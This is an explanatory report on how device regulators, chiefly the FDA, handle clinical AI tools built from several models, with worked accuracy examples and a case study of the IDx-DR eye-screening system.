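# Regulatory expectations for clinical AI tools that combine several models

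## How several models make one clinical tool, and how device law views it

Clinical AI tools are programs that use one or more models to help detect, diagnose, monitor or treat disease. Medical device regulators use the word "model" to mean a mathematical construct that turns new input data into a prediction or other output. Few tools consist of a model alone. For example, an eye-screening program may use one model to reject blurred photographs and another to detect signs of disease, while an insulin-dosing program may feed a model's forecast into a fixed formula. A component is any separable part of a tool, whether a model, a fixed rule, a database or an outside service. The combined system is the finished tool that the doctor or patient uses, with all its components connected and configured.

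Medical device law deals mainly with the combined system, because that is what a company sells and what affects patients. The components still matter to anyone judging the tool, because the combined system can fail even if every component passed its own tests, and a component owned by another company can change after the tool goes on sale.

### Four ways of combining components

In a chain, each component works on the output of the one before it. An eye-screening program might check that a photograph is sharp enough, mark the lesions in it, and then convert the marks into advice on whether to refer the patient. In retrieval-augmented generation, which is also a chain, a search component finds documents and a language model answers from them. If the search returns an outdated guideline, the language model can summarise it accurately and still give wrong advice.

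Parallel detectors all receive the same input, and each produces its result without depending on the others. For example, a single head scan may go to separate models for bleeding, fracture and stroke at the same time. But the person reading the scan gets the false alarms from all of them, and one fault in the scan can distort every result.

An ensemble consists of several models that perform the same task, plus a rule that combines their outputs. For instance, five networks might each score a mammogram for cancer, and the program would display only the average.

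In an agentic system, a model plans and carries out several steps, often by calling other models or tools. For a patient with chest pain, a language model might fetch the blood results, run a separate model on the electrocardiogram, search the hospital's guidelines and draft an assessment. The orchestrator is the component that decides which other components run and in what order. In an ordinary chain, the orchestrator is a few lines of code that always follow the same order, but in an agentic system it is a model, so two patients with the same complaint may pass through different components. The language model at the centre is often a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, commonly from another company, on which a developer builds a specific tool.

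Real products mix these arrangements. A detector inside a chain can itself be an ensemble, and an agentic system can call a chain as one of its tools.

### Why figures for the parts do not give a figure for the whole

Suppose a chain has three steps, each right in 95% of cases. If the result depends on all three being right and their errors are independent, the chain is right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of cases. About one patient in seven would get a wrong result.

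Independence is a poor assumption in medicine, since a blurred image or unusual anatomy tends to cause trouble at every step. If each of the three steps is right in 95% of cases, the chain can be right in anywhere from 85% of cases, when no two steps fail on the same patient and their failures add up to 15%, to 95%, when all three always fail on the same patients. For a case in between, suppose all three steps fail on the worst 2% of images and their errors on the other 98% are independent. To keep its overall 95%, each step must be right on 0.95 ÷ 0.98 = 96.94% of the better images, and the chain is then right in 0.98 × 0.9694³, or 89.3%, of all cases.

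A later step may also correct an earlier step's errors. If errors are again independent, but the second step recovers half of the cases that the first got wrong, then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 92.75% of cases are right after two steps, and 88.1% are right after the third.

How the models are arranged matters as much as how accurate they are. If three models, each 95% accurate, decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, the ensemble is right whenever at least two of them are. When their errors are independent, this happens in 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3% of cases. If the three always fail together, the vote is right in only 95% of cases, the same as one model alone. Correlated errors therefore make an ensemble less accurate than independent errors would, although they have the opposite effect in a chain.

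These calculations hold only if each step still performs at 95% inside the tool, and it may not. A lesion detector that did well on images selected by experts can do worse on the images that the quality checker lets through. Only a test of the combined system can establish the overall figure, though that test alone does not show which component caused the errors.

### What makes software a medical device, and who is responsible for it

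Whether a program is a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning the medical purpose its manufacturer states. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over a software function only if it meets the statutory definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excluded from that definition software for administering a health facility, supporting general healthy living, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Decision-support software is also excluded if it meets certain conditions, including that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. One hospital program can therefore contain both device and non-device functions.

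The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding law, also defines devices by their purpose, and it covers software for diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. According to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025), the status of a language model under the regulation is unclear unless it has a clear medical purpose, while an application built on it for a medical purpose does qualify as a device. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) gives a similar reading of US and European law. It also points out that device requirements apply to the whole development of a product, including the years before anyone adapted the model to medicine, when the developers of a general-purpose model most likely did not follow device rules.

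The manufacturer is legally responsible for the device, even if other firms made its components. Legal definitions of "manufacturer" differ in their details. The definition in AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of an international software standard, includes anyone responsible for "assembling a system" or adapting a device before it goes on the market, even if a third party does the work. A company that only connects other firms' models into a diagnostic product can therefore be its manufacturer.

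Regulators then sort devices by risk. The US classes are I (low), II (moderate) and III (high). Manufacturers in every class have to meet the general controls, which include registration, reports of adverse events and the quality rules. There are three main routes to market for devices that need review:

- **510(k) notification**, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This is the usual route for moderate risk.
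- **De Novo classification**, for a device of low or moderate risk that is new in kind.
- **Premarket approval**, for class III, which requires clinical evidence.

Most AI devices have been class II and have been cleared through the 510(k) pathway. By June 2026 the FDA counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices, the earliest from 1995. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI. In March 2026, however, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI. The designation offers closer contact with the FDA during development but does not authorise sale.

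In the European Union, the manufacturer puts a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets Union law, and the device can then be sold throughout the Union. No central agency authorises devices. For most products in class I, the lowest risk class, the manufacturer makes this declaration alone. For the higher classes, IIa, IIb and III, a notified body must first assess the product's conformity. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that member states designate for this work.

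These routes rest on binding law, but much of what manufacturers read about AI is not binding. Even final FDA guidance only describes the agency's current thinking, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. Drafts carry less weight because the agency issues them only for comment, and discussion papers merely gather views. The document that deals most directly with AI devices over their whole life, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), came out as a draft in January 2025. More guidance may follow, as Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

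### Verification, validation and a word with two meanings

Verification means showing that a part or product meets its written specification. Validation means showing, by objective evidence, that the device meets the needs of its intended use. For the eye-screening chain, verification could show that the quality checker rejects at least 98% of a defined set of blurred photographs. Validation would have to show that clinic staff refer the right people when they use the finished program on their own patients. A tool can pass verification and fail validation, for example when the specification left out a type of camera that many clinics own.

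Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean something else. They commonly divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they compare settings and pick the best version, and a test set, which they hold back. Because they pick the version that scores best on the validation set, that score tends to overstate its performance. A regulator who reads that a company "validated" a detector on 10,000 images could mistake a tuning result for evidence of how the detector performs on patients.

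In its draft, the FDA asks companies not to use "validation" for training and tuning in their submissions. It calls all of that work "development" and reserves the term "test data" for data used in verification and validation. The draft takes its definition of validation from the old US quality regulation, which a new rule replaced in February 2026. The new rule draws on the vocabulary of the ISO 9000 standard, where validation still means confirmation for a specific intended use. The ambiguity is more harmful for a tool with several components, because each supplier may report a "validation" figure and none of those figures has to apply to the combined system.

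### IEC 62304: dividing the software and handling bought-in parts

The main international standard for medical device software is IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is voluntary unless an authority adopts it. It covers software development and maintenance but expressly excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software. *Amendment 1* (2015) refers manufacturers to other standards, such as IEC 82304-1, for validating and releasing the whole product.

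The standard divides software into three levels. The software system is the integrated whole. Any identifiable part of it is a software item, and an item that the manufacturer does not divide further is a software unit. In the eye-screening program, the quality checker, the lesion detector and the referral rule could each be an item. The manufacturer decides how finely to divide the software and may treat an ensemble of five networks as five units or as one. This choice matters because the manufacturer must verify the units separately for riskier software.

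The work the standard requires depends on the software's safety class. Class A software cannot lead to unacceptable risk, class B software could lead to minor injury, and class C software could lead to serious injury or death. According to OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, all three classes require testing of the complete software system, but only B and C require unit verification and integration testing, which checks that software items work together.

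Bought-in parts count as "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which covers any software item that already exists, is generally available and was not developed for use in the medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer cannot apply the label to the whole software system. In every class, it must identify each piece of SOUP. In classes B and C, it must also specify what the SOUP has to do and how well, state what hardware and software the SOUP needs, and evaluate the supplier's published lists of known faults.

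The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, says manufacturers need to specify and test only the functions their device relies on, so they don't have to test a complete operating system. It also says IEC 62304 does not require an audit of the supplier. In its final but non-binding 2023 guidance on "off-the-shelf" software, the FDA goes further for higher-risk devices and expects assurance about the supplier's development methods. Many suppliers cannot or will not provide this, in which case the manufacturer may try to justify the component through its risk management.

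A general-purpose language model from an outside company appears to fit the definition of SOUP, but the duties attached to SOUP fit it less well. Those duties depend on the product having a version number, a list of known bugs and functions that a buyer can specify. A model on a supplier's servers may have only a loose version name and no list of faults that would help a doctor. The manufacturer can still write down what it needs from the model and test for it, but the tests will give little insight into why the model behaves as it does.

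The standard's current text is edition 1.1, which consists of the 2006 original and the 2015 amendment. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) carries a notice that the consolidated version supersedes it. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. The new attempt, IEC's *Health software*, is at the committee-draft stage. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the first committee draft had drawn just under 1,500 comments, that a second was due within weeks, and that publication might slip to 2029. IEC 63450, a separate standard on testing AI devices, is also unfinished. The German version of its draft, DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), was open for comment until 24 September 2026.

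### ISO 13485: the manufacturer's duty to control suppliers

IEC 62304 assumes that the manufacturer already has a quality management system, a documented way of running design, purchasing, production and complaints. ISO 13485, the device industry's international standard for such systems, began as a voluntary standard but now has the force of law in the United States. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates the 2016 edition, and eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system* requires manufacturers to document a system that complies with it. The FDA would have to amend the regulation before a later edition of ISO 13485 could become US law.

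For tools with bought-in models, the purchasing clauses matter most. The manufacturer must set criteria for choosing suppliers, in proportion to the device's risk, then monitor their performance and check what they deliver. Where applicable, it must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before making changes that affect whether the purchased product still meets the purchase requirements. If the manufacturer learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device.

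The US rule also lets FDA inspect supplier audit reports, which the old regulation shielded from routine inspection. FDA confirms this change in *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of answers to manufacturers' questions. A certificate of conformity to ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection.

None of these duties falls on the supplier. A small manufacturer that rents a foundation model from a large supplier must ask for notice of changes, but may have little power to get it. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can stay on a fixed version where the contract allows, test more often, or choose a different component.

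### Two kinds of traceability

"Traceability" has two senses in this field, and a manufacturer can achieve one without the other.

Design traceability means documented links from each requirement and risk to the design element and test that address it. For example, if the eye-screening program might pass a blurred photograph as healthy, the file should link that risk to a requirement that the program reject such photographs, then to the quality checker, and then to the test that showed the checker working. IEC 62304 uses "traceability" in this sense, and for class B and C software the manufacturer must document the links for software hazards.

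Output traceability is the ability to establish which inputs, component versions and settings produced a given output. If a patient complains in June about a result from January, somebody has to find the photograph, the versions of the checker and detector that ran that day, and the referral threshold the clinic had set. For an agentic system, the record would also need the tools the model called, their order, and the documents the search returned. IEC 62304 covers part of this by requiring manufacturers of software in every safety class to identify its configuration, document released versions and archive the software. Those records allow a company to rebuild an old release, but they do not show which release and settings were used for a particular patient.

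A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and the relationships between them, helps with part of the problem. IMDRF (2023), the international forum of device regulators, recommends it because components common to many devices are hard to trace. It was originally intended for security, so that when someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, manufacturers can see which products contain it. However, the list describes only the product and doesn't record anything about individual results.

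### What to ask of any combined system

A device that works when it is released may not keep working. Drift is a change over time in inputs or conditions that can alter a model's performance, such as when a hospital replaces its scanners and the images become slightly different. Suppliers also issue new versions, and manufacturers want to improve their own models. US law lets a manufacturer get specified changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, without making a new submission for each one. Post-market monitoring is the collection and review of evidence on a device's safety and performance after release. It must account for all of these changes, and in a combined system it can track the components, the final output, or both.

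Three questions therefore apply to every rule, device and research system in this field:

1. What must the manufacturer show, or what has it shown, about each component and about the combined system?
2. Can someone trace an output to the inputs, component versions and settings that produced it?
3. What does anyone watch after release, and would they notice if a single component changed or got worse?

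## What the FDA's draft guidance asks for when a device contains several models

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on devices with several models in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions. The draft describes what companies should submit when they apply to market such a device by any of the usual routes. It covers the models, the people who will use the device and the plans for after release. The advice is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

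The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the device centre's plans for that year, the agency put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish only if resources allowed. In April 2026, MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Michelle Tarver, the centre's director, planned to issue final guidance and that staff were reviewing comments. She gave no date, but said to expect "some initial thoughts" on generative AI towards the end of the year. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on that subject in August. Taylor reported that on 1 October the agency moved the final guidance up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. No final text had appeared by early December 2026, so the recommendations may still change. The legal references will change, because the FDA wrote the draft around the old quality regulation and has promised to update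 them.

### Models, functions and the whole device

The FDA distinguishes between a model, a function and a device. A function is a distinct purpose of the product, and it may use several models. For example, a program might check chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancer. One model might reject poor scans, another find the nodules and a third measure them, but all three serve a single function. If the program also stores earlier results and looks up advice on follow-up, those are separate functions.

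In section V, on the device description, the FDA asks companies to explain how the device uses AI to achieve its intended use. For a device with several functions, the explanation "may include" how the AI functions interact with each other and with non-AI functions. The FDA makes the same suggestion for labelling and the public summary, so a hospital could in principle learn how the parts connect. But "may" is weaker than the "should" the FDA uses in most of its recommendations, and companies can keep trade secrets out of the public summary.

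The FDA is firmer about settings. The description should cover everything a user can configure, such as alert thresholds and model parameters. It should also explain who can change each setting, whether a change applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how users can tell which option is active. When models run in a chain, changing one component's threshold changes what the next component receives, so reviewers need this information to know which combinations the company has tested.

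### What to submit about each model

Section IX applies to every model in the device. For each one, the FDA recommends that the company describe:

- the inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters, and the features of the data that the model uses
- how the company trained the model, including any ensemble methods
- for a pre-trained model, meaning one that had already learned from other data, which dataset that was and how the company obtained the model
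- how the company chose any thresholds, the cut-offs at which a score becomes a positive result
- any calibration, which adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a 20% risk score really have the disease
- any quality-control algorithm that screens the input data, even if another company made it
- any processing of the data before or after the model runs.

The description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". For devices with several models, the FDA adds that a diagram of how the models' outputs combine can be particularly helpful. For the lung program, the diagram would show that a scan rejected by the quality checker never reaches the nodule detector. It would also show that the measuring model works only on what the detector finds, so a nodule the detector misses is not measured.

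The FDA leaves open whether each of these models needs its own test on new patients. Section IX covers results from tuning, if the company evaluated the model at that stage. Section X, on validation, mostly refers to "the model" in the singular. An appendix recommends validating all of a device's outputs, but the list of nodules that one model passes to another might not count as an output, because the user does not necessarily see it. A company could reasonably read the draft as asking for a full description of every model, but independent test results only for the finished device.

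### Quality checkers that discard hard cases

The draft does examine closely one way that components affect each other. A quality checker may discard images as "low quality" when they are just difficult. The next model then looks more accurate than it is because it never receives those images, and more patients than necessary go without a result.

The FDA illustrates this with two imaginary phone apps for skin disease, A and B, which use the same diagnostic model. App A has the stricter quality checker. The FDA gives no figures, but suppose that each app photographs the same 1,000 people with the disease. App A rejects 100 photographs, and the model finds the disease in 855 of the other 900, a sensitivity of 95%. App B rejects only 20, and the model finds the disease in 902 of the other 980, or 92%. App A seems better only because its checker rejected 80 photographs that App B's accepted,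 and the model did badly on those.

The FDA recommends reporting the proportion of rejected cases and then recalculating the results as if the model had failed on all of them. This gives 85.5% for app A and 90.2% for app B, which reverses the ranking. The calculation is too pessimistic for a clinic that can take another photograph, but it sets a lower limit. The company should also examine the rejected cases to see whether the checker is discarding difficult ones.

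The FDA does not follow this advice in its own example. The draft ends with a fictional public summary for a program that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The program has quality checks and can return an error message instead of a result. Yet the results table counts all 25,000 recordings as positive or negative, and the summary omits the number that failed the checks. A manufacturer that used this summary as a template would leave out a figure that the appendix recommends reporting.

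### Testing the device in its users' hands

For validation, the FDA focuses on the device as people will use it rather than on the individual models. The test data should be independent of the development data, and the developers should have no access to them. In general, the test data should come from different clinical sites than the development data, because a model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients. The FDA says that a single site is generally not enough and that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", though it does not require that number. Companies that rely on foreign data should explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States, and AI devices may need a higher share of US data than other devices.

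Keeping test data independent of training data is harder when the models come from different suppliers, because a test hospital must not have supplied training data for any model in the device. If the company that sells the lung program bought its nodule detector, it needs to know which hospitals supplied the detector's training scans, and the detector's supplier may not want to disclose them.

The FDA also says companies should process test data only in ways that match real use. Staff should not clean up scans by hand before a test if the finished program will receive them without that cleanup. For a chain of models, this means testing each model on what the earlier components actually produce.

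Results should cover subgroups, generally including those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. They should also cover device configuration where it applies, which matters if hospitals can turn some of the models off. The company needs enough patients for a statistically sound result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. For other subgroups, a reasonable number of patients is enough.

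The more detectors a device has, the more likely at least one is to pass its test by luck. The FDA asks companies to decide in advance how they will control for this. A common test checks whether the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval is above a target. A detector whose true performance only equals the target has a 2.5% chance of passing. If ten such detectors are tested separately and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22.4%. Reducing each detector's chance of passing by luck to 0.25% would bring the overall chance below 2.5%, but would require more patients.

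If the manufacturer claims success only when all ten detectors pass, it doesn't need this correction. But good detectors may then fail as a group. If each has a 90% chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten pass only 35% of the time.

The other important part of validation is testing what the FDA calls the human-device team. The principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA shares with other regulators cover how people and AI perform together, as well as how the model performs in isolation. A standalone test compares the device's output with the correct answer, while a team test measures whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read scans with and without the software. Radiologists might ignore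 a good nodule detector because it raises too many false alarms, and a standalone test would not show that they ignore it.

The balance between these tests depends on how autonomously the device works, and some devices need both. The FDA separately recommends checking that users can find, understand and apply the information the device gives them. To trace a bad result to one model, the company would also have to keep and examine the intermediate outputs, a step the FDA does not discuss.

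The fictional summary also uses a tuning result where a validation result belongs. The Disease X model reached a sensitivity of 87% on data from the tuning stage and 84% in the independent study. The FDA used 87% in the table that compares the program with an older device. This is probably a slip, but it shows how easily a development figure can be used in place of a test result.

### Which version produced a result

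The FDA wants the version history to show any difference between the tested model and the released one, with an assessment of how the difference could affect safety and effectiveness. The main concern is that a company might adjust a model after seeing the test results, so that the test is no longer independent. For a device with several models, the history should presumably cover each one, since a new quality checker can change the results of an unchanged detector.

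In a clinical study, the company should also describe how it will record the version or state of the device used for each patient. The FDA suggests recording this automatically to avoid mistakes. The record provides full output traceability if it includes the versions and settings of all the components, but the FDA asks only about "the AI-enabled device". The draft has no matching recommendation for patients who use the device after release.

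Two binding requirements help somewhat. Most devices must carry a unique device identifier, and the manufacturer must assign a new one when there is a new version or model of the device (a product model, not an AI model). The regulations let the company that labels the device decide what counts as one version, so replacing a component may not lead to a new identifier. The identifier also doesn't record a hospital's settings.

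The other requirement is the software bill of materials. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA used to handle device cybersecurity through its quality regulation and guidance. In 2022 Congress added specific duties for "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must give the FDA a bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The draft guidance refers to this law but never mentions the bill of materials. The law does not mention trained models, so it is unclear how a manufacturer should list one that runs on another company's servers.

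### The monitoring plan

The FDA says in section XI that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release, as part of their quality system. Whether the agency expects to see the plan before it authorises the device depends on the route to market:

- **510(k):** The FDA generally does not require a plan unless monitoring is a special control for that type of device. Special controls are binding requirements for a particular type of class II device.
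- **De Novo:** The FDA may decide that a plan is necessary to control the risks, and can then make it a special control for later devices of the same type.
- **Premarket approval:** The FDA may make a plan a condition of approval.

Companies can also include a plan voluntarily, and the FDA says they should if they rely on monitoring to control a risk. Since most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, many can reach the market without the FDA reviewing a plan. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions whether or not they submit a plan.

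The FDA says a good plan describes how the company will detect changes in performance and watch for their likely causes. These include changes in the patients, disease prevalence, the input data and how people use the device, as well as faults such as missing or duplicate records. The plan should also cover how the company will make corrections and inform users. Some corrections need a new submission, unless an authorised change control plan covers them.

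The list of causes does not include a supplier changing a component. The FDA also does not say whether a company should monitor the outputs that pass between models. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the lung program's quality checker starts rejecting 15% of scans instead of 3%. The nodule detector may be as accurate as before on the scans it receives. A plan that tracks only its accuracy would then miss the fivefold increase in patients who get no result, which a count of rejected scans would reveal.

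The fictional Disease X program calculates its own performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the figures are out of range. A fault that began just after one calculation could therefore affect patients for almost six months before the next one.

### When part of the product falls outside device rules

By statute, the FDA cannot regulate a product's non-device functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect a device function that it is reviewing. The agency's 2020 final guidance on multiple-function products explains how it applies this rule. The guidance is not binding, though the statute is. The guidance also covers device functions that the FDA does not review before sale, or for which it has chosen not to enforce the requirements.

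Under the policy, the manufacturer considers whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review, and whether the effect could increase risk or harm performance. If it could, the manufacturer should address it in the risk analysis, the design documents and the tests it submits. The manufacturer can leave out a beneficial effect unless it wants to claim the benefit in the labelling. The FDA also encourages companies to keep the functions separate in the design, because a function that shares code or data with another is harder to assess independently.

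For language models, the boundary between devices and other software matters most in decision support. To fall outside the definition of a device, a decision-support function must meet four conditions in the statute. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, whether or not that information is about a patient. It must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently and not rely mainly on the software.

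The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the guidance is final but not legally enforceable. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will now exercise enforcement discretion, which means that the function may still legally be a device but the FDA does not intend to apply the device requirements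 to it. The agency could change this position without a change in the law.

The lung program shows how the two policies work together. Finding and measuring nodules is a device function because it analyses medical images. A function that only stores earlier results is not a device function. If a language model also takes the measurement the radiologist has confirmed, searches published guidelines and shows the doctor the recommended follow-up with the passage it relied on, that function could qualify as non-device decision support. If the guidelines allow only one appropriate answer, such as another scan in 12 months, the new enforcement discretion could apply. But if the language model examined the scan, the function would not meet the condition on images.

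The device function may depend on the storage function. For example, a program might calculate a nodule's growth by comparing its current size with a stored earlier measurement. If the storage function returned 4 mm instead of the correct 6 mm, an unchanged 6 mm nodule would seem to have grown to 3.4 times its earlier volume, because volume rises with the cube of the diameter. The manufacturer should therefore include wrong or missing records in its risk analysis and test how the growth calculation handles them. The FDA can review that evidence, but it would not otherwise review the storage function.

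The follow-up advice depends on the measurement, but not the other way around. The FDA has little reason to look at the advice as long as it cannot slow down the device function, change its data or obscure its results. Bad advice about a correctly measured nodule would therefore be outside the review. The doctor sees the measurement and the recommendation side by side in one program, though the FDA may have seen evidence for only the measurement.

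The condition on independent review offers some protection, because the doctor can read the passage, but it is an obstacle for less transparent designs. In an appendix to the AI draft, the FDA accepts that it may not be feasible to explain fully to users why a deep neural network made a recommendation. A function that gave follow-up advice straight from such a network, with no source to check, would have more trouble meeting the condition than one that quotes a guideline.

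### Models from other companies

The draft does not directly address foundation models, whether rented from another company or downloaded as open source, which is a serious weakness. The FDA mentions outside models only in passing. It asks about the data behind pre-trained models, includes third-party algorithms in its advice on quality control, and warns in the cybersecurity section that attackers could exploit biases in a pre-trained model.

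In section IX, the FDA assumes that the manufacturer knows how its models work. A company that rents a language model usually can't identify the training data, architecture or parameters, or describe the model well enough for someone else to build an equivalent. A company that uses an open-source model has the parameters and can keep using the same version, but it may know no more about the training data. The FDA does not say what evidence could make up for the missing information. One possible solution is a master file, in which the supplier gives the FDA confidential details that the device manufacturer does not see.

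In the FDA's defence, the agency based the draft on its experience of reviewing AI devices, and no authorised device is known to use generative AI. The agency also says that the draft doesn't cover everything a submission may need and that its other guidance still applies, including its guidance on off-the-shelf software. The manufacturer can still test a rented model within its own product, as it can with other bought-in software.

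The FDA has not yet answered the criticism in final guidance. It has responded so far by treating generative AI separately, through the August 2026 discussion paper and a plan, also reported by Taylor, to draft guidance on it in fiscal 2027. This work may settle what the manufacturer of the lung program has to show about a rented language model, if the language model's function counts as a device. It would not necessarily help with a nodule detector bought from another company. The detector is not generative, but it raises many of the same questions about training data and unannounced changes.

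## Two devices built as chains: eye screening and insulin dosing

The FDA's published decisions on individual devices show what it has accepted from companies whose products have several components. IDx-DR, which the agency authorised in 2018, screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. UpDoc, which it cleared in December 2025, tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. Both are chains in which an early component controls what the later ones receive. The decisions apply only to these products and do not bind the FDA when it reviews another company's device.

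### How IDx-DR reaches a decision

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. In the United States it is the main cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR lets primary care staff do the screening without needing an eye specialist to check the result. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. The product is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023), and its maker is now Digital Diagnostics.

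A staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a specific camera, the Topcon NW400, and sends them to the company's server. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes an image-quality algorithm that then checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and have good enough focus, colour and exposure. If the photographs fail this check, the operator learns within seconds what went wrong and can try again.

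Photographs that pass go to a set of lesion detectors. Each looks for one sign of the disease, such as bleeding, fatty deposits or microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Most are neural networks, but the one for microaneurysms uses a different technique. A separately trained model then combines their outputs into a single result. If it detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should return for another test in 12 months.

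The developers argue that this design is safer than a single network that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis, because the detectors overlap and a small disturbance in the image is therefore less likely to change the result. They add that the lesions look the same in every ethnic group, which should reduce the risk of bias. The trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race or ethnicity, but it tested only the finished program, so it cannot show that the separate detectors were the reason.

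Abràmoff and colleagues write that the company "independently trained and validated" each network, using more than a million image patches in total. They give no accuracy figure for any single detector, and they may mean "validated" in the engineers' sense. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, lists unit, integration and system tests with their pass criteria, but does not include the unit test results.

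### The trial of the whole chain

The company paid for the main trial and took advice from the FDA on its design. Between January and July 2017, 10 primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed eyes before, and they received four hours of training. If the program rejected a patient's photographs three times, the operator widened the pupils with eye drops and made up to three more attempts. An outside firm locked the software before the study and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

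To establish the correct answers, certified photographers used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each patient's retinas. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the images without knowing the program's results.

Among patients with a usable result, the program found 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The usually quoted figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model adjusts for the fact that the company recruited extra high-risk patients partway through. The program produced a result for 819 of the 852 patients whom the readers could grade, or 96.1%. The company had aimed for a sensitivity of 85%, but the formal test only had to rule out one below 75%.

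An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, which suggested it would miss 3% of patients with the disease, but in ordinary clinics it missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the stricter reference images, the inexperienced photographers and the less selective choice of patients.

The company also checked whether results were repeatable. Three operators with two cameras each photographed some of the same 24 patients, producing 10 sets of photographs per patient. The quality check rejected five of the 240 sets. Of the other 235 results, only one differed from the patient's usual result.

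### Why the quality check needs testing together with the detectors

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The quality check rejects the photographs of 60 patients, 15 of whom have the disease. The detectors find 77 of the remaining 85 diseased patients, so sensitivity measured only on accepted photographs is 90.6%.

The clinic's performance depends on what it does with the 60 rejected patients. If it sends them home without a result, the chain finds only 77 of the 100 diseased patients. If it refers them all to a specialist, 92 of the 100 get a referral, but 45 of the 60 extra referrals are unnecessary. If only a third of the rejected patients keep their appointments, the benefit falls from 15 extra diseased patients to five.

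In this example, a quarter of the rejected patients have the disease, compared with 9% of the accepted ones. Testing the two components separately could miss this difference, because the check might correctly identify every blurred photograph and still exclude the patients who most need a result.

The sensitivity and specificity figures from the IDx-DR trial exclude 33 rejected patients, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed reduces the sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, while counting them as referred raises it to 88.0%. The higher figure is supported by the device's labelling, according to which clinics should retest or refer any patient without a result, and such a patient may have sight-threatening disease. However, Abràmoff and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected patients later saw a specialist. Their worst-case analysis gave a sensitivity of 80.7%,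 but it dealt with the 40 patients whom the expert readers could not grade, not the 33 rejected patients.

In 2022 the company replaced the quality check, and the effect was much like the one in the example. It ran the new version on the stored photographs from the trial. *IDx-DR v2.3*, the public summary republished by Innolitics, gives the resulting comparison, which covers 850 patients, 203 of them with the disease.

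| | Old quality check | New quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rejected | 31 | 41 |
| Rejected patients with the disease | 5 | 8 |
| Diseased patients found | 173 | 171 |
| Sensitivity, rejected patients left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity, rejected patients counted as missed | 85.2% | 84.2% |
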